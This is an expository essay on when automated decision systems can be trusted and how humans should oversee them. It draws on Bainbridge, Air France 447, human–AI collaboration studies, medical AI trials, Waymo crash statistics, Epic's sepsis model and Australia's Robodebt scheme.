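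Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She did not think a person was always the right backup. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the machine should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

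Bainbridge draws on research into memory, attention and process control, but she doesn't measure how often takeovers fail. She predicts that the problem will grow as machines improve, because operators will take over less often. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

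### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft's computers detected that the speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed what happened next in its 2012 final report. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one copilot said they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the procedure that covers this fault. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and slowed down. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds,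 and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

In the original fault, each of the cockpit's three speed displays was wrong for about a minute at most, but the copilots took the aircraft outside the limits of safe flight in less than a minute.

Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. Neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or to deal with unreliable speed readings there. They had practised responding to stall warnings at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. The BEA also noted that crews did not fly by hand at high altitude in their normal work, and that training did not make up for this.

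The equipment made the copilots' task harder. The copilots received no message that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the measurements used for the stall warning as invalid, so the warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the measurements valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, one copilot reacted by pulling the nose back up, which stopped the warning again.

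Lack of practice does not always lead to disaster, since other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise without straying far from their flight paths. But the BEA found that these crews had also repeatedly failed to apply the procedure and had tended to dismiss stall warnings as false. The confusion on Flight 447 was therefore not limited to two bad pilots. The BEA's recommendations included regular practice in flying manually at high altitude and training that includes real surprises.

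The autopilot's disconnection was a referral, since it passed the case to people. The autopilot disconnected because it lacked reliable speed readings, so the copilots took over when their own information was at its worst.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

In many jobs, a machine gives advice and a person decides each time whether to follow it. The person can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice.

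Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated the first error with a simulated flying task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some volunteers had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and it was usually right. When the computer failed to point something out, these volunteers were more likely to miss it than those who watched the instruments without a computer. The volunteers with the computer also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted fully reliable instruments in front of them.

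An experiment with hotel reviews shows the second error. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, report that people who had to spot fake reviews were right 55% of the time and an AI system was right 73% of the time. People who saw the system's answer before deciding were right 69% of the time. They would have done better to accept every answer. For 100 reviews:

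correct with advice = machine's correct answers − right answers rejected + wrong answers corrected

69 = 73 − right answers rejected + wrong answers corrected

So for every 100 reviews, people rejected four more right answers than the number of wrong ones they corrected.

Another team used the same design with pictures of birds. People were right 81% of the time on their own, the machine 73%, and people with the machine's advice 90%. Those with the advice must have corrected at least 17 of the machine's 27 mistakes per 100 pictures.

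Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. That is plausible, because someone has to know about birds to see that a machine has misidentified one. It also means people are likely to be worst at judging a machine's advice in the tasks where they most need it.

### What 106 experiments found

These two results fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. The effects below are differences between average scores, divided by the spread of individual scores. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

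| Comparison | Average effect of combining | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … when people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
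| … in tasks of creating something, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with a machine's advice. But where the machine was better than they were, the machine alone did better than the two together. A firm that lets its staff overrule such a machine will probably lose part of the machine's advantage. If machines keep improving, there will be fewer tasks in which people are better than the machine and the combination beats both.

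Many designers try to help people use a machine's advice well by showing how confident the machine is or by explaining its answer. Neither made a significant difference on average. An explanation may still matter to someone who was refused a loan, but it did not reliably help people decide when to overrule the machine.

The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one hospital or bank. The experiments also tested the compromise only indirectly. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the machine's output and then made the final decision, whereas under the compromise the machine decides the routine cases alone. Only three experiments divided the work between people and machines in advance. In those three, the combinations did slightly better than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better, by 0.22. But the interval ran from −0.42 to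 0.87, so they could easily have done worse.

### Doctors who use language models

Most of those experiments predate today's language models. Doctors have since taken part in several trials with these models, and the first results resembled those with the hotel reviews. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed patients from written cases, some with their usual reference sources and some with GPT-4 as well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

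The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from a model that did so well alone. The researchers suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, held on to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

Later trials were more encouraging. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) describes one in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients rather than how to diagnose them. Using GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes to each case.

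*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a different way for doctors to work with AI. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either combination. The better procedure let clinicians keep most of the benefit of the AI's advice, but there was no sign that they added anything to it.

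The form of the advice can matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found large differences between formats in an experiment with radiology cases. A standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically clear.

Doctors may need the machine's help more than usual when a disease is rare, even though rare diseases are the kind of surprise that people are supposed to handle. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) tested 28 physicians on five cases of rare blood disease. At first, blood specialists did better than the less experienced doctors. After the physicians saw diagnoses suggested by language models, scores rose and the differences between the groups disappeared. Five cases are too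 few for firm conclusions, and some doctors might have improved just by thinking about a case again.

Trials with written cases give doctors no chance to find a fact that is missing from the file, such as a broken leg. Somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to write down, so the doctor and the model read the same facts. In a clinic, a doctor might notice that a patient who denies being in pain winces when sitting down.

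### Do people lose the skill?

The most direct recent test of Bainbridge's warning about fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when doctors who regularly used such a system worked without it.

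A study used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The fall of 6 percentage points had a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the patients were otherwise alike, doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the people in whom they would previously have found one. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, The Hospitalist reports.

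The study was not randomised, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The analysis allowed for patients' age and sex, but other differences could remain. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived. Doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier.

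A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used an AI system. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the system, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group.

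Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also cite a study in which doctors moved their eyes less when a system was marking polyps. A doctor who is used to waiting for the marks may search less actively when they are missing, but may search actively again once the system is permanently removed.

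The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14. They were also learning throughout the trial, from 2021 to 2025, and this ordinary improvement could have hidden some of the loss. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, who found that detection without AI did not decline after doctors began using it.

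AI might even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with an AI system later did better colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors. In all this research, the doctors still handled the instrument and examined the bowel themselves. An operator who only watches a machine stops doing the task altogether, so these studies probably understate the risk Bainbridge described.

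### Building intuition into the calculation

Overriding is a crude way to combine two judgments, because one replaces the other completely. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that instead combined answers from groups of people and AI systems, using more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only machines, because people and machines tended to make different mistakes.

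In *A simple model for mixing intuition and analysis*, Katsikopoulos, Egozcue and Fuentes Garcia worked out when a decision maker should use intuition and when they should use analysis. In one version of their model, intuition means choosing something familiar over something unfamiliar. For example, a tennis fan predicting a match who recognises only one player's name picks that player. If they recognise both, they analyse what they know about them, and if they recognise neither, they guess.

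Suppose there are ten players, which makes 45 possible matches, and the fan recognises seven of them. In 21 matches the fan recognises one player, in another 21 both, and in 3 neither. If recognition picks the winner 80% of the time, analysis 70% and guessing 50%, then:

correct predictions = 21 × 0.80 + 21 × 0.70 + 3 × 0.50 = 33

An expert who knew all ten players and analysed every match would predict 45 × 0.70 = 31.5 matches correctly. Compared with the expert, the fan gets 21 × 0.10 = 2.1 more right in the matches where intuition beats analysis, and 3 × 0.20 = 0.6 fewer right in the matches where the fan has to guess. The researchers proved that using some intuition is best whenever a gain of this kind can exceed the loss.

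The researchers applied the model to invented data and to real data on a Wimbledon tournament and on how patients choose a London hospital. The best mixture used intuition for 25% to 53% of the choices and was 3% to 27% more accurate than analysis alone. But they calculated the best mixture using the right answers, which a real decision maker does not have in advance. The intuition in this model is also a simple rule that a computer could follow, so the result supports mixing methods more than keeping a person involved.

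Another approach is to give the machine the expert's judgment as one more piece of information. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) calls such combinations centaurs. Researchers working with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, tested one on predicting transplant patients' risk of readmission to hospital. The algorithm was much more accurate than the best human expert, and the centaur was more accurate still. The experts therefore knew something useful, even though they would have done harm by overruling the algorithm.

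A simplified version, not the one used at the Mayo Clinic, shows how this can happen:

combined estimate = algorithm's estimate + w × (expert's estimate − algorithm's estimate)

The weight w comes from past cases and reflects how much the expert's disagreements have usually improved the estimate. Suppose the algorithm puts a patient's risk at 20%, the surgeon puts it at 50% and w is 0.2. The combined estimate is 26%, whereas an override would make it 50%.

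This protects patients from a surgeon who sees too many exceptions, but it works badly in a real broken-leg case. If the surgeon has just learned that the patient has stopped taking an essential drug, the surgeon's 50% may be about right, and a weight fitted to ordinary disagreements will remove most of the warning's effect. The surgeon needs some way to report the new fact as well as a number.

### Overriding a decision or withdrawing authority

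People can let a machine decide individual cases and still keep control of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Arthur Kuflik distinguished between overriding a computer case by case and overriding it through periodic reviews. He compared this to how people deal with human experts. A patient may not question every prescription, but can still look back after six months and change doctors if the treatment isn't working.

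Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in control*, argued that people can reasonably defer to an expert, human or machine, but must keep what he called background oversight. They must check from time to time that the expert is doing what they authorised it to do, and be prepared to withdraw its authority.

For bail, hiring and lending, the evidence favours periodic review. The cases are numerous and similar, at least some of the outcomes become known, and people who override individual decisions often make the results worse. A review can also reveal faults that no one could see in a single case. Suppose 5% of a lending program's borrowers normally default, and a change in the economy raises this to 8%. A loan officer can learn almost nothing from one default. A reviewer of 1,000 loans expects about 50 defaults, give or take 7, but finds 80. That is far too many to blame on bad luck, so the bank can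 suspend the program and investigate.

The bank can review its officers' overrides in the same way. If one officer's overrides regularly turn out well, as some bail judges' did, the bank can let that officer keep making them and restrict the others.

Case-by-case overriding makes more sense when people are at least as good as the machine, as they were with the birds, or when they have information that the machine lacks and time to use it. Petrov could compare the satellite's warning with ground radar and with what he knew about how an attack would probably look. Periodic review is not enough for systems like this one, because a later review can't undo a missile launch.

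Aircraft and early-warning systems therefore need someone or something that can intervene immediately. Bainbridge's argument and Flight 447 suggest that a person in this role needs regular practice, including with surprises, and clear information about what the machine has stopped doing. Where even a practised person would be too slow, the safeguard has to be automatic. None of the experiments compared Kuflik's two kinds of oversight directly, so this division is an inference from what went wrong under each.

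The quality of the machine matters as well. Khub's *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* summarises a paper on how people become complacent when they supervise computers. The paper argues that, with some exceptions, nobody should use a computer tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people. If a tool is only slightly better, its advantage may not make up for the mistakes that a complacent supervisor lets through.

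Periodic review still depends on human skill. Kuflik warned that relying on computers becomes more dangerous if people lose touch with the experience and insight that went into programming them. A bank may be right to stop its loan officers from reversing individual decisions. But if it then lays them all off, it may have nobody left who would question why the program refuses every baker who rents a shop.

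## Where is automated decision support safe?

A bank that wants to buy a lending program needs to know whether the program is good enough for its own loans, which it can largely check before the program refuses anyone. It doesn't need to know whether computers generally make better decisions than people.

### Conditions an organisation can check

Kahneman and Klein's five conditions for a formula worth building can serve as a checklist: the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and little chance that change will make the formula obsolete. Researchers who, like Klein, admire skilled experts had long stressed that these conditions are hard to meet, and Kahneman agreed.

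A bank can check much of this in its own records, which show who repaid and how many earlier loans went to businesses like the ones now applying. If the program costs £200,000 and saves £20 of an officer's time per application, it pays for itself after 10,000 applications. The bank can only forecast whether conditions will change, but some warning signs are easy to see. If most of its borrowers work at one factory, the factory's closure could make years of records useless.

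The list of variables is the hardest thing to check, because people can't look up what they have forgotten. The premortem, an exercise Klein developed to counter overconfident planning, could help. A team describes its plan, then imagines that the plan has gone ahead and ended in disaster. Each member takes two minutes to write down why, and the group hears the reasons one by one. The exercise relies on a finding that people think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain. Someone at the bank might think of bakers who rent their shops. But a premortem can reveal only problems that someone in the room can imagine, and a team planning the system at Thule might not have thought of the moon.

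These conditions don't cover how much harm an algorithm does when it is wrong, so an organisation has two more things to check. One is whether it can reverse a mistake. A bank that wrongly refuses a baker can grant the loan a week later, but a hospital can't undo an unnecessary amputation. The other is whether anyone has time to intervene:

time until harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

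Suppose a hospital pump starts giving a patient too much painkiller, and the dose becomes dangerous after 20 minutes. The alarm sounds after one minute, a nurse arrives six minutes later, and it takes five more to find the fault and stop the pump. The total is 12 minutes, so a nurse can safely supervise the pump. At night the nurse takes 15 minutes to arrive, which raises the total to 21 minutes, so the pump then needs an automatic cut-off.

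Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgment, and to watch for changes in its performance and its surroundings.

### Degrees of automation

An organisation can automate part of a decision. *Decision Systems Redux* (Power, Heavin and Keenan, 2019) quotes a 1960 proposal by the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider for dividing the work between computers and people. Computers would evaluate courses of action when there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis, and people would handle very improbable situations when they arose. Many workplaces use a similar compromise today, which depends on somebody being able to tell which kind of situation has arisen.

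Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a finer scheme for deciding what to automate and how far in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic.

A lending program could collect an applicant's bank records, estimate the chance of repayment, approve or refuse the loan, and transfer the money. A cautious bank might fully automate the collecting and estimating but let the program choose only when the loan is under £5,000. The choice can also be partly automated. The program can suggest a decision and wait for an officer to approve it, or go ahead unless an officer objects within an hour. Both settings give the same results while the officer is paying attention, but if the officer stops responding,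 the program makes no loans under the first setting and every loan it has suggested under the second.

People can also do the early functions and leave the later ones to the machine. Power and colleagues describe JUDGE, a 1960s system for sending aircraft to support troops. Experts judged how valuable each target was as it appeared, which was hard to put into a formula, and the computer consistently applied their judgments to work out how many aircraft to send. In tests, JUDGE did better than the conventional method.

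Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They would first assess a design by how it affects the people who remain, including their workload, their grasp of the situation, their complacency and their skills. They would then consider how reliable the machine is and what happens when it makes errors.

The early functions can cause harm even when a person makes the final decision. If a program summarises applications for a loan officer and leaves out the baker's new contract, the officer may refuse a loan that the full file would have justified.

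### When should a machine refer a case?

A machine that chooses actions can still refer some cases to a person. Suppose that a wrong decision costs 100 and that a referral costs 5, mostly for the person's time. If the machine has a probability p of being wrong about a case, deciding it costs 100p on average. For now, assume that the person always gets the answer right. Referral is then cheaper when:

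100p > 5, so p > 0.05

The machine should refer any case in which its chance of error is above 5%. In general:

refer when probability of error > cost of referral ÷ cost of an error

If the person is also wrong sometimes, with probability q, the average cost of a referral is 5 + 100q, and the machine should refer only when p is above 0.05 + q. If the person gets 3% of such cases wrong, the threshold rises to 8%. Referral therefore makes sense only when the person is better than the machine at this kind of case by enough to justify the time it takes.

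The harm from a referral can also change from hour to hour. When the power cut in San Francisco made Waymo's cars request help at once, each new request lengthened the queue. If a backlog raises the harm from a referral from 5 to 30, the threshold rises from 5% to 30%, and the machine should handle many more cases alone.

The rule needs an accurate value for p, and a machine may not have one when a case is unfamiliar. Imagine a clinic whose program checks 1,000 photographs of moles for signs of cancer. The clinic's usual camera took 950 of them. A new camera, which tints the skin, took the other 50. The program reports a 1% chance of error for every photograph. It is right about the 950, but it gets 60% of the tinted ones wrong:

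cost of referring nothing = (950 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.60) × 100 = 3,950

cost of referring the 50 tinted photographs = 950 × 0.01 × 100 + 50 × 5 = 1,200

The program refers nothing, because 1% is below 5%. Even if the clinic later noticed that about 4% of all answers were wrong and adjusted the program to report 4%, the program would still refer nothing. An error estimate can be correct on average but badly wrong for the cases that most need a person.

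Higher stakes partly protect against this. If a mistake costs 100,000 rather than 100, the threshold for asking for help falls to a 0.005% chance of error, so a machine that is 99.9% certain must still ask. By that standard the warning system at Thule should have referred its alarm to a person, and in effect it did. But a hospital can't refer every photograph. It needs a second rule that doesn't depend on the program's confidence, such as having a person look at any photograph from a camera the hospital hasn't tested.

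### Breast screening in Sweden

The best trial of a referral system in medicine is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. MASAI tested whether an AI system could pick out the mammograms that need only one reading. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the AI or to the usual two readings (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

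The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored below 10, and two read each scan that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans, but the radiologists were told to read each scan before turning the marks on. A radiologist made the decision about every woman, so this was decision support. But the choice between one reader and two was an automated decision, because it took effect without anyone reviewing it.

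Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
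|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The result for interval cancers is weaker than some of the publicity suggests. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if interval cancers rose by at most 20%, so it passed. The trial shows that the procedure is not much worse than two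 readings, but not whether it prevents any interval cancers.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 may have been cancers that would otherwise have been found later, and finding them early could save lives. Some may never have gone on to cause harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive grade of very early cancers, which is reassuring. Results from later rounds of screening should help to show how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

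Breast screening meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions unusually well. Laboratory tests and a cancer registry eventually show who had cancer, and tens of thousands of women are scanned in nearly the same way. A woman recalled by mistake has further tests and goes home. A missed cancer is harder to correct, although most women have another scan within two years. The trial covered one country, one type of X-ray machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, so the results may not hold at a hospital that differs in any of these.

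### Driverless cars in approved areas

Driverless cars can be safer than human drivers, even though their errors can kill and nobody can step in during the second before a collision. Researchers can test whether they are safer by counting crashes.

Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 4 car does all the driving without a person, but only under specified conditions, such as certain places and weather. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The comparison left out freeways, where the driverless cars did not operate.

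A direct comparison of reported crashes would have been unfair to the cars. Their operators had to report even a scraped underside, while people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read a description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Collision Repair Mag gives the human total as 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles. The rates per million miles are:

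Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28

human drivers: 900,509 ÷ 222,000 = 4.06

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by IIHS, the insurers' institute that employed the researchers, breaks this down by city. The gap in Waymo's favour was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had about two crashes in that distance at the overall rate, so one crash more or less would have changed the result greatly.

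Insurance claims show a similar result without relying on a subjective judgment about which crashes a reasonable person would report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

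In more recent figures, Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. In San Francisco it reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found a 35% reduction in all reportable crashes there. The two reductions are not directly comparable because they count different sets of crashes. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used rates for the whole urban area.

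Some of the reduction in injuries has a simple cause, which is that driverless cars often have nobody in them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at crashes above a minimum severity and found an injury in 28% of those that involved driverless cars, compared with 66% of those that involved human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap:

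(37.5 − 21.8) ÷ 37.5 ≈ 0.42

But Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than its benchmark predicts, and empty seats can't explain fewer injuries outside the car.

The evidence for Waymo's driverless cars is strong because there is a lot of it and it comes from the company, an insurers' institute and insurance claims. However, all three rely on Waymo's mileage figures. The evidence covers city streets in a few places. Other driverless-car companies don't publish the mileage researchers would need to calculate their crash rates.

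### A sepsis alarm that missed most patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic, an American company that supplies patient-record software to hospitals, built a model that estimates each patient's risk every few minutes and alerts staff when it is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The task seemed well suited to automation because hospitals have many similar patients and staff usually have hours to act.

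*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. One measure was the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, which would be 0.5 for a coin toss. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

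Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model raised an alert in 843 of those. It also raised more than 6,000 false alarms. For every 1,000 stays, the results were roughly:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

Staff who responded to every alert would have examined about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and would still have missed two-thirds of the cases. Doctors had already spotted many of the flagged patients. The alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

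The referral rule shows how little information the alerts gave the staff. Suppose an examination counts as a loss of 5 and a missed case of sepsis as a loss of 100, so staff should examine anyone whose risk is above 5%. The risk was 12% (22 ÷ 181) for patients with an alert and 5.4% (44 ÷ 819) for patients without one. Staff would have to examine both groups, as they would without the model.

Part of the problem may be that sepsis has no single agreed definition or moment of onset, so the model's makers and the Michigan researchers measured slightly different outcomes. Sepsis prediction therefore does not fully meet the condition that the outcome be reliably measurable. According to the health news site STAT, Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

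### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one line of arithmetic to a familiar situation, with no learning system involved. Australians on welfare had to report their income every fortnight because their payment depended on what they earned in that fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. From 2015 to 2019, the government divided people's annual income by 26, compared the result with what they had reported, and demanded money back from people who seemed to have reported too little.

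Suppose a woman works for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She claims welfare for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earns nothing. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the program assumes A$1,000 in every fortnight. If, to simplify the real rules, welfare falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the program calculates:

apparent debt = 13 × 0.50 × (1,000 − 200) = A$5,200

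She owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but people often go on welfare because their income has just changed, so the program made its worst errors among the people it was built to check.

The scheme had a measurable outcome, a huge number of similar cases and low running costs. It failed the condition about variables because it used averaged annual income in place of actual fortnightly income. This failure is hard to blame on the limits of foresight, because the royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the law.

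The government had automated one too many of the four functions. Officials had long compared tax and welfare records by computer, but they treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, for instance by asking an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, a mismatch could become a debt without an official making those enquiries. If someone did not reply, or could not find payslips from several years earlier, the program used the average.

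In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. It could refund the money, but it could not undo the distress. The royal commission heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

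The government could have taken months to check each debt, whereas a driverless car has a fraction of a second to respond to a child in the road. That time protected nobody, because the scheme's designers had removed the step at which an official would have used it to intervene.

### Operating ranges and local tests

These cases suggest four safeguards, some better supported by evidence than others. One is to let the machine decide only under specified conditions, called its operating range. Waymo's cars are the most successful example. Their record shows that a machine can be safe within such a range, but not how much of that safety comes from the limits, because nobody has measured how often the same cars crash outside them.

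Restricting a machine to a range of conditions works only if the machine or its owner can tell when a case falls outside that range. A city boundary, a type of road or a model of camera is easy to check, but "normal traffic" is harder, as became clear when thousands of traffic signals went dark in San Francisco.

The sepsis model is the best argument for local testing. A hospital can run a model for a few months with its alerts hidden from staff, then compare the alerts with what happened to the patients. At Michigan's rate of 66 cases per 1,000 stays, 1,500 stays would include about 100 patients with sepsis. If the model caught 33 of them, the hospital could be fairly confident that it catches between 24% and 42% of sepsis cases. That is precise enough to reject a model that is supposed to catch most cases.

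Local tests can't do the same for rare disasters. In Austin, by Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.17 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. If Waymo's cars were no safer than that, the chance of seeing no such crash would be:

chance of none = e^(−0.17 × millions of miles)

If the cars were only as safe as people, they would have had a 91% chance of causing no serious injury in the 555,000 miles they had driven in the city by the end of 2024, so a clean record at that point would have been almost no evidence that they were safer. By June 2026 they had driven 21 million miles there without a serious injury, and the chance of that would be about 3% under the same assumption. It took most of that distance on public streets to get a clear answer. A company that enters a new city has to rely on its record elsewhere, on simulations and on the argument that the new city is similar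 enough.

### Monitoring and fallbacks

A test shows how a system performed at the time of the test. The mix of cases may change afterwards, so an organisation also has to monitor the system in use. The organisers of the MASAI trial set a safety limit in advance, requiring more than 3 cancers to be found per 1,000 women in the AI group. When they checked the results after 80,000 women had enrolled, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

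That limit would have detected a large drop in the number of cancers found, but not a moderate one. In the group without AI, radiologists found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women. A rate of 4 in the AI group would have been within the limit, although radiologists would have missed about 44 more cancers among its 40,000 women. The comparison group was a better monitor than the fixed limit because it showed what radiologists would have found without the AI. A hospital that adopts the system could keep such a group by giving a small random share of scans two readings, whatever their score.

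Monitoring can also be too slow. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the researchers published the interval cancer results in January 2026. Hospitals can detect some changes sooner. The AI's makers set it to give each risk score to about a tenth of scans. If a fifth of scans suddenly scored 10, a hospital would know within days, without waiting for diagnoses, that something had changed, perhaps the X-ray machine or the mix of patients.

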